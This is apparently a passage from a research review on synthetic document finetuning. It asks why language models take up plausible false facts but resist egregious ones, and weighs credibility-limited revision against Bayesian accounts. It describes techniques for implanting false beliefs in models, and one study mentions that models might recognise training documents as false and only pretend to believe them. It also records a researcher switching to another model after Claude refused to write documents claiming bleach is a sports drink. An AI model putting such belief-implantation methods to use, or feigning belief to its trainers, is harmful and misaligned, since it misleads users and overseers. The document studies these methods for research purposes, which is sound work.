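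Models also sometimes refuse to write the training documents for a claim. The researcher who ran the honey replication also tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B that bleach is a good sports drink. Claude would not help write the documents, so the researcher used a Qwen model instead. The trained model scored poorly on open questions and on the side-by-side test, and another researcher suspected that some of the documents contradicted the claim or failed to mention it. If so, the low scores reflect flawed documents and are weak evidence of how the model treats absurd claims.

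The tone of the synthetic documents is another possible cause. When Slocum and colleagues asked trained models whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact, probably because the documents contain so many words expressing surprise. One example training conversation about cakes describes 450°F as "not a suggestion, but an established technical protocol", whereas a real recipe just gives the temperature. Arguing for the temperature suggests that somebody disputes it, and a model may learn to associate the number with disagreement.

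But documents for more plausible claims can also express surprise. The universe context for the Fibonacci claim, one of the subtle falsehoods, calls the claim one of the "most fascinating discoveries in behavioral economics". The published word counts compare synthetic documents with web pages, so they don't show whether documents about egregious claims express more surprise than those about other false claims.

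Sutradhar and Roger's final edit deletes hedging and allusions to the truth, but editing may not remove every sign that a claim is surprising, because surprise can be part of the claim itself. Their Antarctic claim states that the ice sheet's thickening contradicted all climate projections, and a training document about Jupiter's Great Red Spot presents its disappearance as a shock.

Poor documents are therefore a plausible cause, but the evidence is indirect. To test this better, researchers could count the contradictions, direct statements and words of surprise in the documents for each claim, rewrite the documents until the categories matched on all three counts, and then train new models. Sutradhar and Roger's generator would suit this well, because it already varies whether a document states the fact outright, elaborates on it, assumes it as background or mentions it in passing.

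### Facts that the model recalls but does not use

A model can learn a fact and still fail to use it because nothing in the task prompts the model to recall it. In May 2026, a team at Apollo Research described this as one of the biggest hurdles in its work with SDF. Its models recalled the implanted information when asked about it directly, but in later tests the information did not affect their reasoning or actions. Anyone who saw only the later tests could easily mistake this for disbelief.

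The team got better results by making the documents resemble the test. Suppose the test is to reorganise TypeScript code. A document stating that EU regulators prefer defensive programming may have no effect, but one stating that EU rules require a particular kind of error handling in TypeScript services is much more directly connected to the task. Putting the test's own prompt at the start of each document helped most, although it made some models much worse as chat assistants. A claim about what regulators prefer is not absurd, so implausibility need not be the reason a model fails to use a fact.

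The standard recipe may add to the problem, since its web pages and document tag make the model less likely to mention the implanted fact. The Apollo team dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, because it wanted the model to mention the fact. Slocum and colleagues found that some other ways of reducing unwanted mentions lowered uptake.

Researchers found evidence that how readily a model mentions a fact is separate from whether it represents the fact as true. They told models that recent training had taught them something false and asked them to guess what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when told that the new information was true.

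Models might recall egregious claims less readily because the old answer is so familiar. A model trained on thousands of recipes strongly associates a request to program an oven for cakes with 350°F, but it has no older version of an event after its knowledge cutoff to recall instead. This could explain some of the low scores on practical tasks. It can't explain why models reject egregious claims on the side-by-side test or when criticising a passage, because those tasks already show the model the claim.

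Implanted facts also surface in response to unfamiliar wording. Slocum and colleagues trained their models on English documents, then translated the open questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and uptake did not change. But these were still direct questions, and the Apollo team's models also did well on direct questions.

A simple experiment could show whether a model fails to recall an implanted fact or rejects it. Just before asking the model to program the oven, the researcher would ask it for the usual temperature for cakes, without suggesting a number. If the model previously programmed 350°F but now answers with the implanted 450°F and uses it, the earlier problem was probably recall. If it answers 450°F but still programs 350°F, recall was not the problem. The researcher could also check whether the model considers and dismisses the implanted temperature in its written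 reasoning or never mentions it.

### How scoring and selection affect the gap

When a model's answer mentions neither version of a fact, its score depends heavily on the judge's instructions. On questions about consequences, such an answer counts as agreeing with the true version, but on numerical estimates, it is excluded from the score.

Suppose that 30 of 100 answers use the false detail, 10 use the true one and 60 mention neither. The score is 30% if all answers count, but 75% (30 out of 40) if those that mention neither are excluded. If a model recalls egregious claims less often, counting all answers will make it seem to disbelieve those claims more than the second method will.

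On open questions, the judge marks an answer as ambiguous if it contains substantial elements of both versions. Egregious claims probably produce more ambiguous answers, because the model has learned so much that conflicts with them. Removing ambiguous answers could raise or lower the score, depending on which answers remain.

Some facts also combine several claims. The false baking advice includes the 450°F oven, frozen butter, olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter cup of vanilla. A model might adopt the temperature but still recommend soft butter. A single score for the whole set cannot show which claims the model adopted, and the claims may differ greatly in plausibility.

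The choice of facts also affects the high-uptake end of the scale. Of Slocum and colleagues' five supposedly false events from after the cutoff, the Minnesota attacks really happened and two others are close to the truth. Physicists at Aalto University in Finland announced a new quantum theory of gravity in May 2025, and Turkish police detained Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, though on the 19th and not the 15th. If the training documents match the list, some of the high uptake in this category comes from learning real or nearly real news. That would exaggerate the contrast with egregious facts but would not affect the contrast between egregious facts and the other two categories.

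Scoring is unlikely to have created the whole gap, because egregious facts also do badly on the side-by-side test, which depends much less on how a judge interprets an answer that gives neither version. Researchers could easily check how much the scoring rules matter by rescoring their saved answers and reporting, for each fact, the percentage that give the false version, the true version and neither. To deal with the problem of hand-picked facts, they could draw a random sample from a large collection, such as Sutradhar and Roger's 10,280, and measure each claim's plausibility before training.

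### Whether models weigh the source

A model might also learn less from documents that appear to come from unreliable sources. If documents about absurd claims tend to look unreliable, the model could learn those claims less well even if their absurdity had no direct effect.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of sources by rewriting their finished documents. They replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones, replaced them with believable fictional ones, or removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. None of these changes made much difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered uptake on some tests, particularly the side-by-side test, where the universe contexts themselves are technical. But this change often made the documents more generic too, so the drop in uptake may have nothing to do with authority.

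The result is good evidence that SDF can work without famous names, but weaker evidence that models ignore sources during training. With tens of thousands of documents supporting the same claim, uptake of many facts may already be so high that a better source would barely raise it. A more sensitive test would use far fewer documents, near the point where models start to favour the false version.

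Models can learn to treat sources differently. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "qwerty" is a tag for the source and "xyz" is the alias. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases. The answers fitted the person named in the definition when it carried the reliable tag, but never when it carried the unreliable one.

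In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions, and then tested whether it could answer questions about those aliases. It did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size.

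The model learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how it used them afterwards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it may have come to treat the tags as something like "the following statement is true" and "the following statement is false". Definitions with a new tag worked better on the direct questions than those with the reliable tag, which does not quite fit this explanation, and the researchers could not explain why.

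The two studies are compatible. In the alias experiment, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was useful, and the model had many chances to learn this in the first stage of training. In ordinary text, the name of a university is a much less reliable sign of whether a particular sentence is true. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their tags less reliable, the effect shrank.

Models also weigh the source of a text they read in the prompt. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models that accept both images and text by changing the apparent publisher of news articles while controlling their content. In some models, the brand or web domain affected credibility judgements more than the quality of the article's sourcing did. The author's name and signs of authority mostly had no significant effect. This may be relevant to the SDF result, because Slocum and colleagues changed the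 people and institutions in their documents, which are not the same as the publisher.

Other work on prompts shows how to separate a source's credibility from a claim's. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies sources such as newspapers, governments and social media using conflicting claims that are equally plausible. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) keeps the claim the same and varies the source, using fictional informants with identical track records. An SDF experiment could combine these designs with the alias method. Researchers would teach a model that one publisher is reliable and another is not, then attribute both plausible and egregious claims to each. If distrust of the source explains the poor uptake of egregious claims, attributing them to the reliable publisher should remove much of the gap in uptake between plausible and egregious claims.

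### Documents that call their own claim false

The most direct way to discredit a document is to label it false. Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every training document, saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts of the story were untrue. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

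The disclaimers reduced uptake of egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones, which training still implanted. The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimers and recognised the documents as false. The researchers saw the same pattern when they put the warnings in synthetic conversations.

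An equal loss of log-odds for all claims could also make disclaimers appear to work only on claims that are already hard to believe. A loss of 2 would take a plausible claim from 98% to 87% and an egregious one from 80% to 35%. The measured loss for plausible facts seems to be smaller than this, but many of their scores are so close to the maximum that a real loss could be hard to see. Repeating the experiment with fewer documents would show whether disclaimers also weaken plausible claims when their scores start lower.

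An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with a system prompt containing the false universe context, labelling it false, and telling the model to act as if it were true. When they removed the prompt, the models did not believe even plausible claims. A similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents prevented uptake of egregious facts and substantially lowered side-by-side scores, but did not fully prevent uptake of the other facts.

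Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction leads the model to learn the material as part of a role, separate from how it normally answers. A simpler possibility is that the model could predict the training answers from the false story, which was in the prompt in full, leaving less for its weights to learn. The longer disclaimer is some evidence against this, because it also included a summary of the story and did not stop the model from taking up plausible claims. A direct control would be to train on the same conversations with the same story in the prompt, but without calling it false or telling the model to pretend.

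## Whether the pattern amounts to credibility-limited revision

A cautious person who hears that gravity follows an inverse-cube law will probably not believe it and will keep all their existing beliefs. Logicians have a precise theory of such reasoners, called credibility-limited revision. If models trained on synthetic documents fit the theory, we could say that they reject egregious facts, and that the plausibility gradient is not just the result of weak methods or poor documents.

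None of the experimental teams describes its results as credibility-limited revision, so this reading is an interpretation. Slocum and colleagues come closest when they warn that future models might recognise training documents as false and then ignore them or pretend to believe them. But they present this as a risk, not as an explanation of their results.

### The success postulate and its weaker versions

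The standard theory of belief revision is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Revising K by a new sentence α gives a new set, K ∗ α. Under the theory's success postulate, revising by a sentence always yields belief in it:

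α ∈ K ∗ α

A reasoner who revises by the inverse-cube law must adopt it and drop the inverse-square law, along with enough other beliefs to stay consistent.

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, abandon this postulate because real people often reject what they are told. They add a set C of credible sentences and define a new operation:

K ∘ α = K ∗ α if α is in C

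K ∘ α = K otherwise

This operation satisfies a weaker postulate, relative success:

α ∈ K ∘ α or K ∘ α = K

The reasoner either comes to believe the new sentence or keeps exactly the beliefs it already had.

In one version of the theory, C depends on a set of core beliefs, and a sentence is credible only if it is consistent with them. This fits the gravity and Kansas examples, since a model's core beliefs might include basic physics but not the result of a state referendum. The model could then accept a false result but reject a false law of gravity. Booth, Fermé and colleagues, in *Credibility-Limited Revision Operators in Propositional Logic*, also give insufficient plausibility as a reason for rejecting new information.

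However, the theory explains less than it may seem to, because Hansson and colleagues call a sentence credible if revising by it leads to belief in it. By that definition, saying that a model did not take up a claim because the claim was incredible only restates that the model did not take it up. To explain the result, researchers need a separate measure of credibility, such as the claim's log-odds before training.

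The theory of credibility-limited revision doesn't describe a mechanism. Hansson and colleagues prove that any operation satisfying a short list of postulates, including relative success, is a credibility-limited revision for some set C of credible sentences. This includes a training run too weak to change any belief.

Garapa (2022), in *Two level credibility-limited revisions*, adds a middle level for sentences that are only half credible. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, write the outcome for such a sentence as

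K ⊙ α = (K ∗ α) ∩ K

The reasoner keeps only those old beliefs that would have survived if it had accepted α, but it does not adopt α. Someone who found the inverse-cube law half credible would stop believing the inverse-square law and have no settled view about how gravity weakens. The two-level version satisfies a weaker form of relative success:

α ∈ K ⊙ α or K ⊙ α ⊆ K

A reasoner who does not accept the new sentence may lose beliefs but cannot gain any.

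### An argument in four premises

The case for reading the experiments as credibility-limited revision can be set out as follows:

1. Some claims fail to be taken up.
2. The model's prior beliefs determine which claims fail, and the method does not.
3. A claim that fails leaves the model's beliefs unchanged.
4. The model integrates a claim that it accepts as ordinary revision would.

The argument depends on premise 2, which is not part of the formal theory. Without that premise, "incredible" could just mean "too hard for this method to implant".

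The first premise is true on the side-by-side test, where models often choose the true account over an egregious fact they were trained on. It is less secure on open questions, where models often adopt egregious facts. Scores for these facts were still rising at the largest dose that Slocum and colleagues tried.

### Prior beliefs and method both matter

There is good evidence that prior beliefs affect which claims fail. A claim's log-probability before training partly predicts its uptake afterwards. Prompting works very differently from SDF but also does badly on egregious facts, so the likely common factor is how those facts relate to what the model has already learned.

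But uptake also depends on the method. In Hansson and colleagues' definition, C, the set of credible sentences, can depend on the reasoner's beliefs, but not on how often or how forcefully the reasoner encounters a sentence. Using more documents, using more varied documents and training all the weights have each increased uptake of egregious facts. ROME can also make an initially improbable answer the most probable one almost every time, at least on the edited prompt.

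Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to believe a fact only when a tag in the prompt stated it. They compared three learning rates, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. With the tag present, belief reached the same level at all three rates. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained level at the lowest rate, but the model still believed the fact at the other two, which were at least twice as high. The model's prior beliefs were the same each time, so they cannot explain the difference.

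Defenders of the credibility-limited reading could turn to a later version of the theory. Sauerwald (2024), in *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces*, describes a reasoner by an epistemic state Ψ, which includes its beliefs, Bel(Ψ), and can include other information that guides later revisions, such as a ranking of possible worlds by plausibility. Relative success becomes

α ∈ Bel(Ψ ⊛ α) or Bel(Ψ ⊛ α) = Bel(Ψ)

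Here, when the reasoner rejects a sentence, only its beliefs have to stay the same, and the rest of its state can change. A reasoner could reject a report a hundred times, find it slightly less outlandish each time, and then accept it. This would explain why the number of documents matters. But the postulates constrain these changes so little that they would fit almost any relationship between the number of documents and uptake. The observed relationship is therefore no evidence for the theory.

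A different picture of core beliefs fits the results more naturally. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who describe beliefs as a web. Beliefs at the centre are harder to overturn than those at the edge, but a reasoner may eventually give up any of them. This would explain why egregious facts take more training to implant, without making any of them impossible to implant.

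### What a failed claim leaves behind

The inverse-cube law is the clearest problem for the premise that a failed claim changes nothing. The gravity model rejected the law when asked to find errors in a passage. If that counts as failure, relative success requires all of the model's beliefs to be the same as before training. But after training, the model used the law to solve physics problems, so it had neither accepted the law nor kept all its earlier beliefs.

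The two-level version doesn't fit this case any better. It allows a model to lose beliefs about gravity but not to gain new ones. It also predicts that the model will be undecided, but the gravity model gave definite, incompatible answers in different situations.

The usual scoring removes ambiguous answers and refusals, so other models may have become undecided without anyone noticing. Suppose a model gives the false version in 20 of 100 answers, gives the true version in 20, and says it is unsure in 60. It scores 50%, the same as a model that confidently gives each version half the time, but only the first model resembles a reasoner who finds the claim half credible. To test the two-level version, researchers would need to count the unsure answers separately and check whether they increase after training.

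Changes in unrelated judgements are weaker evidence against the premise. In the larger model tested in *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, training never fully implanted the false baking advice, yet it lowered the truth probe's scores for plainly true statements. This slightly resembles the two-level version, in which an agent can lose beliefs without gaining any. However, that version removes only beliefs that conflict with the new claim, and false baking advice does not conflict with the Great Wall being in China.

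Training on ordinary mathematics had a similar effect, so the false claim may not have caused the damage at all.

Hansson and colleagues also give an example that suggests a new experiment. You might believe a report that explorers in Australia have found a living tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time, but reject a report that they have found both the tree and a living dinosaur. If rejecting the combined report leaves your beliefs unchanged, you will not come to believe in the tree either.

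A universe context is also a combined report, because it surrounds the main claim with many supporting details. Researchers could add the same plausible invention, such as the name of an observatory's founder, to documents about the inverse-cube law and documents about a believable discovery. If the model rejects egregious universe contexts as a whole, it should learn the founder's name only from the believable documents. If it learns the name equally well from both sets, it is not rejecting whole contexts, although it might still be rejecting individual sentences.

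### The verdict depends on what counts as belief

The gravity model fits different theories depending on which of its answers we treat as its beliefs:

| What counts as belief | Does the model believe the cubic law? | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|
| Its answers to physics problems | Yes | Ordinary revision |
| Its judgement when asked what is false in a passage | No | Credibility-limited revision, if its other judgements of this kind are unchanged |
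| Its behaviour across all contexts | In some contexts only | Neither, because the model has no single consistent set of beliefs |

The credibility-limited reading is strongest if only explicit judgements count as beliefs. But researchers implant facts mainly to change how models behave, and under this definition a model could design a satellite's orbit using the cubic law without believing it. Under the looser definition used in the SDF work, a model believes a claim if its behaviour fits the claim across many contexts. That definition leads to the last row of the table.

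Hase and colleagues discuss a possible reason for this inconsistency. A language model learns from text by many authors, and some researchers think it simulates different people in different contexts instead of having beliefs of its own. If so, an edit might change the beliefs of one simulated person and not another. The gravity model might write as a physicist in the invented world when it solves a problem and as an ordinary fact-checker when it reviews a passage.

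If a model's beliefs depend on context, we could attribute a separate belief set to it in each context and say that revision succeeded in one and failed in another. But researchers could then reconcile the theory with any inconsistent result by adding another context. To be useful, the theory would have to predict in advance which contexts share a belief set.

### How well models integrate the claims they accept

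The remaining premise is that a model integrates an accepted claim as ordinary revision would. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) explains that in credibility-limited revision, the operation ∗ represents what the reasoner would do if it had to accept the new sentence. The reasoner would have to adjust its other beliefs, not just repeat the sentence.

It is hard to say what adjustments should follow an edit to a fact about the real world. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building an artificial world. They wrote rules that made some facts likely given others. For example, where a person studied affected their probable occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from these rules and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, which let them calculate what an ideal reasoner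 should believe after each edit.

They then edited the language model with a rank-1 adapter. In one case, they changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

When an edit should have changed a related answer, the language model agreed with the Bayesian model about the edited fact 100% of the time, but about the related fact only 1% of the time. The average error in its probabilities for the related facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. The edited model also often did not assign a high probability to the statement that the edited sentence "is true".

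These edits satisfied the success postulate on the edited sentence but did not amount to ordinary revision. The model was very small, and Hase and colleagues note that a larger one might do better. They did not test SDF, which spreads claims much further.

SDF documents often state the consequences of the implanted fact, so SDF's success is not clear evidence of revision. A model that mentions the abortion ban in the Kansas story may have learned it directly from the documents instead of inferring it. Researchers could test this by leaving one obvious consequence out of the universe context, removing any document that mentions it, and checking whether the model still infers it.

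For egregious facts, nobody may know what the right inferences are. Hase and colleagues use the example of a moon made of cheese. This would change so much of the solar system's history that some questions, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock, have no obvious answer to compare with the model's. The premise is therefore most plausible for believable facts implanted with SDF and hardest to test for egregious ones, which matter most to the argument.

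### Bayesian updating predicts similar curves

AGM and credibility-limited revision deal only in full belief, so a sentence is either in K or not. Hase and colleagues prefer a Bayesian standard, in which beliefs come in degrees. Bayes' rule has a simple form in log-odds:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln[P(documents | claim true) / P(documents | claim false)]

The last term measures how strongly the documents support the claim. If it is the same for every claim, the equation is identical to the one for an equal push from training. Someone who thinks the documents are 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false will add 4.6 to its log-odds. Claims that started at probabilities of 0.30, 0.001 and one in a million then rise to about 0.98, 0.09 and 0.0001. These results are almost the same as after a training push of 5, and no experiment with 24 facts could distinguish the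 two.

Either process can also imitate two-level revision. Suppose that we count a statement as believed when its probability is at least 0.95. A push of 5 then has these effects:

| Claim's probability before | After | What the model believes afterwards | Two-level outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 | The claim | Accepted as credible |
| 0.001 | 0.13 | Neither the claim nor its negation | Treated as half credible |
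| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | The negation, as before | Rejected as incredible |

Adding the same number to each claim's log-odds produces all three outcomes, without any rule for rejecting claims. With an increase of 10, the middle claim would count as credible too. So a model could fit two-level revision perfectly without rejecting anything, and the theory would then describe the results at one size of increase without explaining them.

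Bayesian updating also makes it harder to interpret a dose curve that levels off. If the documents were independent, even very weak evidence would add up. With 40,000 documents, each only 1.001 times as likely if the claim is true, the log-odds would rise by about 40, enough to overcome almost any doubt. But a reasoner who suspected that one author had invented all the documents would treat them as little more than a single report, and its belief would stop rising however many it read. A plateau below full belief would count against the method merely being too weak, but it could come from either reasonable distrust of the source or a fixed limit on which claims the model finds credible.

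The Bayesian and method-strength views do differ on other predictions. Rereading a document gives an ideal Bayesian no new evidence, yet extra passes through the same documents have often increased uptake. Raising the learning rate shouldn't make the documents better evidence either. Both results suggest that the strength of training matters separately from the evidence. A defender of the Bayesian view could reply that the model extracts only part of the evidence in each document on the first pass, which is probably true when training takes small steps.

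Another difference concerns how much evidence lies behind the old belief. In Hase and colleagues' Bayesian model, the probability of an answer after an edit is

P = (c + n) / (S + n)

where c is the new answer's count before the edit, S is the total count for all possible answers, and n is the weight given to the edit. Both counts include one imaginary observation of each answer. Take two new answers that both start at 1%, one with counts of 1 out of 100 and the other with 100 out of 10,000. An edit with a weight of 1,000 raises the first to 91% but the second to only 10%.

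If a training method pushes every claim by the same amount in log-odds, two false claims that start out equally plausible should end up equally probable, even if one contradicts much more of the earlier training text. Researchers could test this by comparing such pairs. If the claims that contradict more text are harder to implant, the model is behaving more like a Bayesian reasoner that weighs new evidence against old. If the amount of text makes no difference, the simpler view that uptake depends on starting plausibility and the strength of the method is enough.

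### Declining a claim in training and rejecting it later

The credibility-limited and Bayesian accounts both describe a reasoner who assesses new information and then decides how far to accept it. SDF has no separate step for this. For each document, the training procedure changes the weights to make the document's words more probable. It doesn't first test whether the model would classify the document as true, and the model has no way to block the update.

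Hase and colleagues argue that models may never have learned to revise their beliefs. A model first learns to predict a fixed collection of text, and later training rewards truthful answers according to a fixed set of human judgements. Neither stage requires the model to update its beliefs sensibly as the world changes, so more training on predicting words is unlikely to make use of that skill.

The strongest evidence for this distinction comes from *Negation Neglect*, in which Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that told a false story while repeatedly warning that it was false. One such story was that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. When the researchers put the same documents in the prompt, the models identified the story as false. But after training, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave answers that fitted the false claims 88.6% of the time on average,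 up from 2.5% before it.

A reasoner that rejects incredible claims should have rejected these, because the documents came with warnings not to believe them. A Bayesian reasoner should not have treated the documents as strong evidence for the claims either. The model could evaluate the warnings when it read them in a prompt, but this did not stop it from taking up the claims during training. However, its high scores do not show that it would choose the false account in a side-by-side test, so it may have used some claims without endorsing them.

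Slocum and colleagues also found that disclaimers had little effect on the uptake of plausible facts, though they did reduce the uptake of egregious ones. To explain the result for plausible facts, they suggest that during training the models either do not use their ability to spot false documents, or recognise the documents as false and absorb the content anyway. Under both explanations, being able to recognise a falsehood is not enough for a model to reject it.

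What a model represents as it processes a document can still affect what it learns. Instructions to pretend can prevent uptake, and models can learn to rely more on definitions marked with a tag that has been reliable. These effects work by changing how the update affects the model, though they could make training resemble a decision to accept or decline a claim. A clear warning that a claim is false often fails to prevent uptake.

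Rejecting a claim later is much closer to the situation that Hansson and colleagues describe. When the gravity model looks for errors in a passage, it can compare the claim in the passage with what else it has learned. Hase and colleagues also point to evidence that users can persuade chatbots of some false claims but not others.

Credibility-limited revision may therefore describe conversations better than training. To test this, researchers could take a model that has not been trained on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, state the claim in a conversation, confirm that the model rejects it, and then give the model physics problems in the same conversation. Under relative success, a rejected claim leaves beliefs unchanged, so the model's answers should match those it gives when nobody has mentioned the law. If the claim still affects its calculations, the theory fails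 for conversations too.
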